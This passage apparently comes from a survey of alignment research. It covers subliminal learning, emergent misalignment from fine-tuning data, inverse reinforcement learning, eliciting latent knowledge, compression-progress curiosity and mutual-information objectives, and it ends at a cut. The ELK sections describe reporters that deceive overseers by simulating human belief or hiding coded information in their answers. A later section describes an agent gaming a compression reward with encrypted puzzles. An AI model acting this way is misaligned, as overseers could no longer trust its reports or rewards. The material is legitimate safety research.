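A small experiment shows the same effect without language. In the version described in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and twenty extra outputs that stand for nothing. One copy of the network, the teacher, learns to recognise digits. A second copy, the student, starts with the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match only the teacher's twenty extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it acquires some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits.

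In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested what teacher and student need to share. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model, and counted how many students preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did. Every row of the table below except the last concerns Pythia, a family of small open models.

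| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

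So a shared initialisation is not strictly necessary, but transfer within one model is far stronger.

The numbers also contain more signal than they seem to. Tang and colleagues drew new sequences at random, using only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers. These sequences still transmitted 40 to 92 per cent of the preference in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how training on numbers could affect a model's preference for animals. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, which changes both its attitude to owls and, for no meaningful reason, its choice of numbers. The student learns a similar shift because this helps it predict the numbers, and so it also acquires the preference. When the researchers removed this direction from the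 teacher while it was writing the numbers, the student acquired almost no preference for owls. Students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher did not learn the shift. The loss therefore determines which pattern of numbers the student learns, and the structure of the starting model connects that pattern to owls.

Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without a system prompt. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small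 Pythia model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. Still, the sensitivity to context resembles what happens after inoculation.

### Can better data solve the problem?

One reply is that the objective worked correctly in all these cases and somebody chose the wrong data, and there is much truth in this. In the experiments with matched controls, training on correct advice or secure code did not cause emergent misalignment. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), where half of each fine-tuning dataset was ordinary conversation, only one of six models trained on bad advice became significantly misaligned. Wang and colleagues used about 200 benign examples to suppress misalignment from insecure code.

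Diluting bad data is less effective than these tests suggest. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mixture, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them as a Python string. They also trained GPT-4o on harmless recipes mixed with fish recipes that contained poison. It answered normally when someone was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when it was a fishing trip.

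Removing harmful data requires someone to recognise it, which is not always possible. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment using data that expressed only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers written by people, and even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. In subliminal learning, a filter has already removed every reference to the trait. A curator would have to know which model generated the numbers used for training, and the numbers do not include that information.

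Sometimes the teacher writes no text that could be filtered. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, had a student write its own answers to harmless prompts while a misaligned teacher only supplied probabilities for the tokens the student had chosen. The student still became misaligned, and more so than students trained on the teacher's answers. With the same teacher, changing the prompts or answers altered how much misalignment passed to the student, but the teacher determined which kinds of task the misalignment affected most.

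The reply would succeed if a dataset covered every situation with the intended response, but designers also want the right behaviour in situations they did not foresee. To choose data for those situations, they need to know how a particular starting model will generalise. The distances Li and colleagues measured help somewhat, because they show before fine-tuning which prompts a harmful dataset is most likely to affect. But someone must first suspect the dataset, and both the choice of test prompts and the harm scores depend on a judge's view of what counts as harmful.

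## Using simplicity and compression to find the intended goal

One long-standing hope is that a preference for simple rules will determine what a system should do in situations its training data do not cover. Suppose that throughout its training, a household robot fetches whatever its owner asks for. The rule "fetch what the owner asks for" fits this record, but so does "fetch what the owner asks for until 2030, then hide it". The second rule is longer because it adds an exception to the first. If designers rarely intend such exceptions, a learner that prefers short descriptions will usually find the intended goal.

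Ray Solomonoff gave this preference a mathematical form in 1964. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, explain it by imagining a monkey that types random binary digits into a universal computer U. The probability that the monkey types a program that outputs x is

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over all programs p for which U(p) = x

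A program p that is |p| bits long has a prior probability of 2^−|p|, so each extra bit halves its weight. A learner with this prior discards the programs that conflict with its data and predicts with the rest, according to their weights. If the robot's exception takes 20 extra bits to state, the rule that includes it gets about a millionth of the weight of the plain rule.

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly. The minimum description length principle is easier to apply. The learner takes a manageable set of hypotheses and chooses the one with the lowest total description length, L(M) + L(D|M). A hypothesis that gets some of the data wrong can still be chosen if it is short enough to offset the extra length needed to list its mistakes.

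Solomonoff's prior and minimum description length both favor short descriptions that fit the data. They identify the intended goal only if every competing description of the data is longer.

### Goals that explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer what someone wants from what they do. Most methods assume that people act rationally, apart from random slips. But people also err in systematic ways, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* whether a preference for simplicity could replace that assumption.

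A person's behavior can be modeled with two unknowns, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives every action in every state a value between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies the action the person takes in each state. The planner therefore contains all the person's skills, biases and weaknesses. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

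Suppose Ana is offered a biscuit in the morning and another in the evening. She leaves the first and eats the second. A friend might say that she wants to eat healthily but gives in when she is tired. The table compares this explanation with four others.

| Explanation | Planner | Morning reward (leave, eat) | Evening reward (leave, eat) | What would maximise the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | Takes the better action in the morning and the worse one in the evening | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Never eating biscuits |
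| Indifferent | Leaves the biscuit in the morning and eats it in the evening, whatever the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | What Ana does |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | The opposite of what Ana does |
| Weak will, negated | Takes the worse action in the morning and the better one in the evening | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Always eating biscuits |

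Every row reproduces Ana's behaviour exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. Watching Ana for longer would not rule them out, because the argument already assumes the observer knows what she does in every state.

The choice between the rows affects how someone would help Ana. A helper who accepted the first row would put the biscuits away in the evening, while one who accepted the last would offer them all day. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best achievable result. For any policy a helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. The helper cannot rule out that reward function by observing Ana, because every reward function fits her behaviour when combined with some planner.

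### Why the shortest explanation does not help

Results of this kind usually disappear once the learner prefers simple hypotheses, but this one does not. Any pair that explains Ana's policy yields the policy when one applies the planner to the reward, which takes a very short program. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy:

K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant. Conversely, a program for the policy becomes an indifferent planner if it simply ignores its input. Adding a reward of zero costs almost nothing:

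K(indifferent planner, 0) ≤ K(π) + c

The indifferent pair is therefore within a few bits of the shortest possible explanation, and a similar construction works for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Even if the shortest program for Ana's behaviour worked through her wish to be healthy and her tiredness, one could still call the entire program the planner and pair it with a reward of zero.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it must specify how strongly each bias distorts each choice. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. A description of Ana's biases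 would therefore contain judgements that her behaviour does not determine.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last claim as a conjecture, and it is the least secure part of the argument, but the case against simplicity does not depend on it. If the reasonable pair were as short as the degenerate ones, a simplicity prior would still give them similar weights. The negated pair is an even clearer problem. It differs from the reasonable pair only by two changes of sign, and they prove that the two pairs have nearly the same complexity, so a simplicity prior barely distinguishes a goal from its opposite.

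The proof depends on the programming language, since a language could be designed to make the reasonable pair the shortest. But its designer would already have to know what Ana wants. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as choosing the largest of several numbers or reversing a sign, which ordinary programming languages can do.

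Other measures of simplicity also fail to rule out degenerate explanations. Counting running time does not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a degenerate explanation could still meet this requirement by using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the others.

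### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting rationally. No amount of observation can establish them. Two such assumptions are enough to settle the biscuit example. If a biscuit is worth the same to Ana at any time of day, the greedy explanation fails. If her morning choices also show what she really prefers, only the weak-will explanation is left. But someone who thinks people are more honest with themselves in the evening would conclude from the same behaviour that Ana really wants the biscuits.

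Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want. They suggest that details of how a person reaches a decision might help too. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her cards would beat almost any hand he could have, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that he will win. These opposite goals lead to the same call through different reasoning. If Alice were a program, one could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this requires knowing which of the program's variables stands for the cards, which is another instance of the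 symbol grounding problem.

Much of the later work accepts that some model of the planner is necessary and studies how accurate it has to be. The common model of random slips makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Ana eats a biscuit on half of her opportunities, so if the time of day does not affect the reward, this model implies that she doesn't care whether she eats biscuits, when in fact she has a regular lapse. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no model of human behaviour will ever be free of such errors, so it matters a great deal whether a small error in the model produces a small or a large error in the inferred reward. It also points out that a wrong reward may be harmless if the only purpose is imitation. For example, Ana's greedy reward is ideal for imitating her but useless for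 helping her keep to her diet.

### Asking a predictor what it knows

Designers could train a system to tell them what its plans will lead to and then judge those plans themselves, instead of inferring goals from behaviour. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why simplicity may select the wrong system here too. They imagine a vault that uses AI to protect a diamond. A predictor receives camera video and a complicated plan for operating the vault, and predicts what the camera will show next. People then choose a plan whose predicted video looks good.

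A plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the picture, although nobody who watches the video could tell. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They suppose that its developers train it on cases simple enough for people to answer with confidence. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in training:

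- A direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every position in the room, the translator looks through the positions for the diamond.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

In the training cases people are right, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. But when there is a picture in front of the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

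The simulator may be simpler than the translator because it needs a model of human reasoning but not a dictionary of the predictor's concepts. Suppose it takes a million bits to describe how people draw conclusions from a video, and 100 bits to relate each of the predictor's concepts to human ones. With 1,000 concepts, the translator takes 100,000 bits and is the shorter reporter. With 100,000 concepts, it takes 10 million bits, while the simulator still takes one million. A preference for short programs would then become more dangerous as predictors became more sophisticated.

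Real systems may not work this way. Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that succeed in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible counterexample. They also find it plausible that translation is the most natural way to answer questions, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening. This also means that penalising slow reporters gives the translator some advantage, but they conclude that the penalty does not solve the problem on its own.

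### Mistakes in the labels

Human errors make the problem worse. Suppose that people mislabel 1 per cent of the training cases, and that their mistakes follow from how they interpret the videos. Under minimum description length, a translator needs a list of these exceptions, which adds about 0.0808 bits per case. A simulator reproduces the mistakes and needs no list. Even if the simulator itself takes 10,000 more bits to state, it gives the shorter total description after about 124,000 cases, and its advantage grows with more data of the same kind.

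Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in a formal model in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent honest if it reports whatever its own model of the world makes most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally simulates the evaluator, and so is dishonest. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, a training method that is indifferent between agents with optimal training performance may produce either an honest agent or one that simulates the evaluator.

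The theorem about a perfect evaluator is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It applies only to training methods that are indifferent between equally successful agents, so it does not cover a method that prefers, for example, those with shorter programs. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the dictionary of concepts that could make an honest reporter so long. The theorem does show that correct feedback is not enough to guarantee honesty, so something else in the training method has to favour honest agents.

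### Rewarding a reporter for useful information

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report on latent knowledge, offered prizes for training methods that would favour the translator. According to *ELK prize results*, the Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, totalling $274,000. A proposal could win if it overcame all the counterexamples the Center had listed so far. Several of the winning ideas used compression, and the Center found new counterexamples to them.

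One family of proposals uses the fact that a translator's answers reveal more about the predictor's state than a simulator's do. If the diamond is safe in one case and stolen in another, but the videos are identical, the simulator gives the same answer twice while the translator's answers differ. Developers could therefore train an auxiliary model to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter for the number of bits its answers save the auxiliary model in describing the predictor's state. This number is the usable information, in Xu and colleagues' sense, that the answers provide.

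But an answer can be informative without being true. A reporter that reversed the true answer to every question people could not check would save just as many bits, provided the auxiliary model learned to reverse the answers back. Other codes could save even more. Suppose people could not check 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to each is "yes" 90 per cent of the time. Each truthful answer has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so together they carry at most 469 bits. A reporter that used the answers as an arbitrary code for other facts about the predictor's state could convey up to 1,000 bits.

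Some entrants tried to prevent this by requiring answers to be consistent with one another, which makes hiding a code harder but not clearly impossible. The reporter could give answers that describe a coherent story matching the video, and use the details the video doesn't show as the code. In the Center's simplest example, these details are about the far side of the moon. Developers could leave out questions about irrelevant details like these, but whenever people cannot rule out tampering, the video also leaves many relevant details open, including whether tampering took place.

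Another winning idea was to compress the predictor's state before passing it to the reporter. The compressed version would have to contain enough information to answer a large set of questions, but too little to reconstruct the video. The hope is that a reporter without the video could not infer what a person watching it would believe.

In the Center's counterexample, the compressor itself simulates a person. It could work out which answers a person would consider likely after watching the video, then use the shortest code for that distribution. The result would be smaller than any encoding useful for direct translation, because it would omit every detail that means nothing to people. It would also preserve their mistakes. In this case, stronger pressure to compress makes the intended solution less likely.

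It is unclear whether any real compressor could do this. The most obvious method would have to go through every possible world, and the Center expects the best practical compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others. These counterexamples therefore show that compression could produce a dishonest reporter, but not that it usually would. In 2021 Paul Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 per cent.

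### Compression as a goal in itself

All these methods use compression to identify some other goal. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has long proposed compression as a goal for curious agents. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), an agent stores everything it observes and keeps improving the program that compresses this history. Its reward is the number of bits that each improvement saves:

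reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

where C is the cost of encoding the history. A dark room is boring because its description is already short, and a screen of random noise is boring because its description will never get shorter. Newton's law of gravity would earn a large reward because it shortens the record of every falling apple. Schmidhuber argues that the same drive explains much of science, art, music and humour.

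Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, where a reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) objected that finding the essence of things is only one part of intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recalls in MIRI's 2016 talk *AI Alignment* that he objected from the audience that an agent with this goal would do best to build a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

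Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. To an agent that cannot break the cipher, the result looks random, so storing it takes a million bits. Once the device displays the key, the agent can replace those bits with an instruction to encrypt a million zeros with that key. If the program for doing so takes 10,000 bits, the agent gains about 990,000 bits of progress. The next time, it already has the program, so it gains almost the full million.

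This trick is close to the best an agent can do. Over its lifetime, an agent cannot save more bits than it receives, and encrypted zeros let it save nearly all of them. Scientific data usually contain noise that no theory can compress, so honest research would earn less reward for the same amount of data. Although the formula rewards discoveries, an agent that maximized it would produce and solve pointless puzzles.

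According to Yudkowsky, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the only goal an AI would need. *Driven by Compression Progress* makes the more modest claim that curiosity is a built-in aid for agents that rarely receive external rewards, and it acknowledges that the real goal of many systems is to solve external problems. The objection is much less serious for such an agent, as long as its external rewards outweigh the attraction of the puzzles.

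Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits a similar objection to Steve Rayhawk and works out when it applies. In Rayhawk's version, a generator expands a secret seed of n bits into a sequence of 2n bits, and the agent later gets access to the seed. The outcome depends on how the agent counts the cost of computation:

- If running time is free, revealing the seed earns nothing. The agent could already describe the sequence with a short program that tries every seed until one matches the beginning.
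- If cost grows with the logarithm of running time, as in Schmidhuber's speed prior, the reward is only about log n. For a 256-bit seed this is about 8 bits.
- If the agent cannot search through all the seeds, it earns about n bits, and a larger n makes the reward as large as one likes.

So the objection fails for an agent with unlimited computing power. But Schmidhuber intended the principle for agents with limited resources, which can benefit from the trick. Looks proposes weighting data differently, so that progress on books or human faces counts and progress on pseudorandom sequences does not. This would remove the incentive, but designers would have to specify which data matter, which compression was supposed to make unnecessary.

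Herrmann and Schmidhuber's recent work addresses a different problem, how an agent can tell in advance what is worth studying further. They define interestingness as expected future compression progress. Under Solomonoff's prior, they prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially as the search continues without one. They found the same trend when they ran up to 2.3 billion small programs in each of three simple computing systems. They conclude that, in general, the most promising object to study is the one that yielded progress most recently. This rule does not protect against Yudkowsky's device, because a device that revealed a new key every minute would always have yielded progress recently.

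They respond to the worry that their account disregards content by arguing that taking content into account amounts to choosing a prior. An experienced agent might learn, for example, that mathematical proofs tend to reward long study and that noisy data soon stop yielding anything. But such a prior predicts which data will compress and, unlike Looks's weights, doesn't specify which data are worth compressing. An agent that had seen Yudkowsky's device before would correctly predict that the next batch of encrypted zeros would compress extremely well.

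## Using mutual information to say what matters

Looks's weights are one way to tell a system what matters. Another is the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999. The designer names a relevance variable Y, the quantity worth keeping information about. The method then looks for a representation T of the data X that contains a lot of information about Y and little else about X:

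maximise I(T; Y) − β I(X; T)

T depends only on X, so it cannot contain more information about Y than X does. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the penalty for each bit that T keeps about X. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, point out that ordinary classifier training corresponds to β = 0, since minimising cross-entropy on the labels raises a lower bound on I(T; Y) without penalising extra bits about X.

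### One collection of photographs, two representations

Suppose a collection has 1,024 photographs, each equally likely to come up, so identifying one takes 10 bits. Each photograph shows either a dog or a cat and was taken in either sun or rain, with all four combinations equally common. The table gives scores for four representations, using a trade-off weight of 0.2.

| Representation T | I(X; T) | I(T; animal) | I(T; weather) | Score if Y is the animal | Score if Y is the weather |
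|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 10 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| "Dog" or "cat" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| "Sun" or "rain" | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both labels | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last two columns use the same photographs, formula and compression penalty. Only Y differs, and it determines whether the best representation keeps information about the animal or the weather.

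The designer's intention therefore enters through Y, usually as a set of labels. The formula uses only the joint distribution of photographs and labels, so its result doesn't depend on whether the labels match what the designer had in mind. If every dog in the collection stood in the sun and every cat in the rain, animal and weather would be interchangeable in the formula. A weather detector would then score 0.8 even if the designer wanted an animal detector.

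In this example, the best representation is a copy of the label. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that this happens for every compression weight between 0 and 1 whenever each input has exactly one correct label, as in many classification datasets. Any one-to-one renaming of the label does equally well, since mutual information doesn't depend on what the labels are called. If T is limited to half a bit, it can reach the optimum by recording the animal in a random half of the photographs and leaving the rest blank. Kolchinsky and colleagues conclude that a representation can be optimal without being a useful summary of the data. They show that much the same holds when the inputs nearly determine the labels.

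### Colour words

The bottleneck is more useful when X determines Y only loosely. Colour is an example, because people see neighbouring shades as similar and use one word for many of them. Colour also provides the best evidence for a link between the bottleneck and human meaning.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, used data from 110 languages of non-industrialised societies and from American English. Native speakers had named each of 330 colour chips. In the model, a speaker has a colour in mind and chooses a word, and a listener uses the word to infer the colour. An efficient vocabulary minimises

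I(M; W) − β I(W; Y)

M is the speaker's mental representation of the colour, W is the word and Y is the colour itself. The first term measures how complex the vocabulary is, and the second measures how accurately it conveys colours. In this version β multiplies accuracy instead of complexity, so it can exceed 1, and a larger β favours a richer vocabulary. If β is 1 or less, one word for all colours is optimal. As β grows without limit, every colour chip gets its own word.

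All the languages lay close to the theoretical limit. Their average deviation from the best possible trade-off was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under a rival principle in which complexity is the number of common colour terms. The artificial vocabularies on the limit, which differ only in β, also had categories similar to those of the real languages. Their average dissimilarity was 0.18, where 0 means identical categories, compared with 0.47 for the rival principle. Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated these figures by testing each language with a model fitted to other languages.

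The model takes a good deal from outside the formula:

- It places colours in CIELAB, a space designed so that distances reflect how different colours look to people, and represents each mental colour as a Gaussian blur in that space.
- The width of the blur comes from research on how far apart two colours must be for people to distinguish them comfortably.
- The listener is ideal, and draws exactly the right inference from each word.
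- The model needs to know how often speakers have each colour in mind. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated this from the naming data and averaged it over languages.

Colour naming depends on communicative need as well as perception, as the title of *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) indicates. If someone shuffled the chips' positions in the colour space, and shuffled how often speakers need each chip in the same way, the optimal vocabularies would have the same complexity and accuracy, but their categories would group shades that look unrelated to people. The bottleneck explains how a language might divide colours efficiently, given which ones look alike and how often people mention them.

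A different Y gives a different account of what colour words are for. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* used the kind of object in a photograph, such as an apple or a banana, as Y and the object's average colour as X. It had some success in finding colour categories like those of natural languages. Outside colour, *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applied the bottleneck to names for animals and household objects. For kinship terms, *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) notes that it is unclear how to estimate the cognitive limits that link a relative to a speaker's representation of that relative. For colour words, colour science supplied the equivalent limits as blurred perception.

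### Colour words in artificial systems

Efficient colour names may not require human biology. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on a game in which one told the other which colour it had seen. The networks developed vocabularies that balanced accuracy against complexity much as human languages do. This balance depended on the networks exchanging discrete symbols, which limited how much information they could pass to each other.

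Language models learn from text that already contains human colour words, so a model with a good colour vocabulary could have copied it from that text. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, therefore ran two experiments. In the first, they asked 39 models to name the 330 chips with English words, presenting the colours as numerical codes or, if the model accepted them, as images. Many models did badly. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model matched English most closely, and models that were larger and trained to follow instructions generally did better.

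In the second experiment, Imel and Zaslavsky assigned made-up words to colours at random, showed a model a sample of the assignments, and asked it to label all 330 chips. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. People who play this game gradually turn random vocabularies into orderly ones. Four large models did the same, and their vocabularies came close to the bottleneck's limit after about four rounds. Gemini reached the range of complexity found in human languages, while the other three ended up with simpler systems.

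Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models are not merely repeating English and have a bias towards efficient categories. The made-up words support this, but knowledge of colour may have helped. The prompt called the numbers "features" without mentioning colour, but they were standard colour codes, which are common online. When Imel and Zaslavsky gave Gemini circles described by a radius and an angle, it struggled until they replaced the numbers with pictures. All the models struggled to match English when the colours were given as coordinates in CIELAB, the space that best reflects how colours look to people.

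A perfectly efficient vocabulary may be the wrong one for a particular purpose. A language with one word for all colours is also perfectly efficient, but it would be useless to someone sorting ripe tomatoes from green ones. The trade-off parameter β determines how many distinctions the vocabulary makes, and its value has to come from what speakers need.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* shows what can happen when there is no Y at all. It scores a set of categories C by

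I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of an item from the centre of its category)

where lower is better, and the distances come from a language model's own embeddings. Clusters drawn from the models scored better than human categories such as "bird" and "furniture", which the paper attributes to people giving up compactness for flexibility. But the clusters came from k-means, an algorithm that minimises the same squared distance in the same embeddings, so the human categories started at a disadvantage. The scores had no correlation with the models' results on MMLU, a test of knowledge. Human categories may well be efficient for some purpose that distance in an embedding does not reflect.

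### Learning from matched pairs

Labels are expensive, so much work on learning representations uses pairs instead, such as an image and its caption, or two crops of one photograph. The learner tries to raise the mutual information between the members of a pair. Computing this exactly is usually impossible, so learners raise a lower bound. The most popular, InfoNCE, turns the problem into a matching game. Given K pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), the learner must find the right partner for each item among the K candidates:

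I(X; Y) ≥ E[(1/K) Σᵢ log₂ (p(yᵢ|xᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ p(yᵢ|xⱼ)))]

In practice, a learned score usually replaces the probabilities. The fraction compares how well yᵢ fits its own partner with how well it fits the K candidates on average. Since that partner is one of the candidates, the fraction can't exceed K, and the bound can't exceed log₂ K. With 256 candidates, the bound is at most 8 bits, even if an image and its caption share 20 bits.

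The designer influences what the learner picks up by choosing the pairs and the wrong candidates. If the learner must match pictures with captions, and each batch has one dog and one cat, recognising the animal is enough. If every picture in the batch shows a dog, the learner must use the weather, the breed or some other detail.

*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen et al., 2019) showed that higher mutual information does not necessarily give a better representation. The paper used invertible encoders, which transform an image without losing any information, so the true mutual information is already at its maximum and training cannot raise it. Training on a matching objective still made the representations more useful to a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Other invertible encoders, deliberately trained to do badly, had the same mutual information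 but were less useful to such a classifier than the raw pixels. The success of these methods must therefore owe much to the design of the encoder and of the function that scores the pairs. Unlike Shannon's measure, usable information would distinguish these encoders, because it depends on what a limited predictor can extract.

### What samples can establish

A further problem with using mutual information as a guarantee is that samples can establish only a limited amount of it. Suppose X is a random string of 1,000 bits and Y is an exact copy, so that they share 1,000 bits. A researcher who draws 1,000 pairs will see 1,000 different strings, each with a perfect copy. But if, unknown to the researcher, the source picked its strings from a fixed list of a million, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no repeats, and X and Y would share at most 20 bits. Without further assumptions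 about the source, the researcher cannot confidently claim more than 20 bits.

David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved a general version in 2018. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can use N samples to give a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information greater than about the logarithm of N. Doubling the bound therefore requires roughly squaring the number of samples.

Some estimators can give larger values, but they are less reliable. *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) contrasts InfoNCE with another bound, NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. InfoNCE gives stable estimates that can be far too low, while NWJ has less bias but varies much more from sample to sample. An objective can be useful for training even when it estimates mutual information poorly, but a rising estimate shows only that the system is getting better at the matching game.

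### Matching replies to written principles

Some alignment methods include a statement of the designer's wishes in the mutual information objective. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) introduce one such method, SAMI, in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*. Its relevance variable is a constitution, a short list of written principles. SAMI aims to raise the mutual information between the constitution and the model's reply to a given query.

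A language model first writes the principles and their opposites. For dialogue, this produced four constitutions, combining "helpful" or "not helpful" with "harmless" or "not harmless". The opposite of the harmless principle includes the instruction "Disregard ethical and legal integrity." Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a query x from a dataset, without any human answer or rating.
2. Draw two constitutions, c₁ and c₂, and have the model write a reply to the query under each, y₁ and y₂.
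3. Compute the probability π(y|x, c) that the model gives each reply under each constitution.
4. Adjust the model so that each reply becomes more probable under its own constitution relative to the alternatives.

The loss for a reply yⱼ has one part that compares constitutions and one that compares replies:

−½ log [π(yⱼ|x, cⱼ) / Σₖ π(yⱼ|x, cₖ)] − ½ log [π(yⱼ|x, cⱼ) / Σₖ π(yₖ|x, cⱼ)]

Suppose someone asks how to pick a lock. Under a law-abiding constitution the model suggests a locksmith, and under the opposite one it gives instructions. The probabilities in the table are made up, and they are relative because only their ratios matter.

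| | Law-abiding constitution | Opposite constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a locksmith | 3 | 1 |
| Gives instructions | 1 | 3 |

Each reply has a share of 3/4 in its row and in its column, so the loss is −log₂(3/4), or 0.415 bits. If training raised the ratio from 3:1 to 99:1, the loss would fall to 0.014 bits.

Fränken and colleagues trained the model for three rounds. Each round started from the original model but used replies from the previous round's model. They then asked GPT-4 which of two replies better followed the desired constitution. The figures below show how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's reply. Mistral-7B-Instruct is the ordinary instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B, and Mixtral is a larger model from the same company.

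| Trained model and task | Writer of the principles | Against the original model | Against Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, helpfulness | Claude Opus | 66% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B, harmlessness | Claude Opus | 77% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Mixtral, summaries | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63% | 65% |
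| Mixtral, summaries | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |

The gains over the original models are clear, but the comparison with instruction training is less impressive. Each figure comes from 250 queries, so a 54 per cent result could easily be chance, and Mixtral was already slightly ahead of the smaller instruction-trained model before SAMI. Still, the method needed very little training, with only six updates to the original model in the last round, and principles from a weak model worked about as well as those from a strong one.

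Fränken and colleagues used so few updates because training for too long can make the model produce gibberish. The loss also favours longer replies in dialogue, so they corrected the win rates for length. They note that the method needs principles varied enough to provide useful contrasts, and a model that already connects the principles with the right behaviour at least weakly.

### When a reply is merely recognisable

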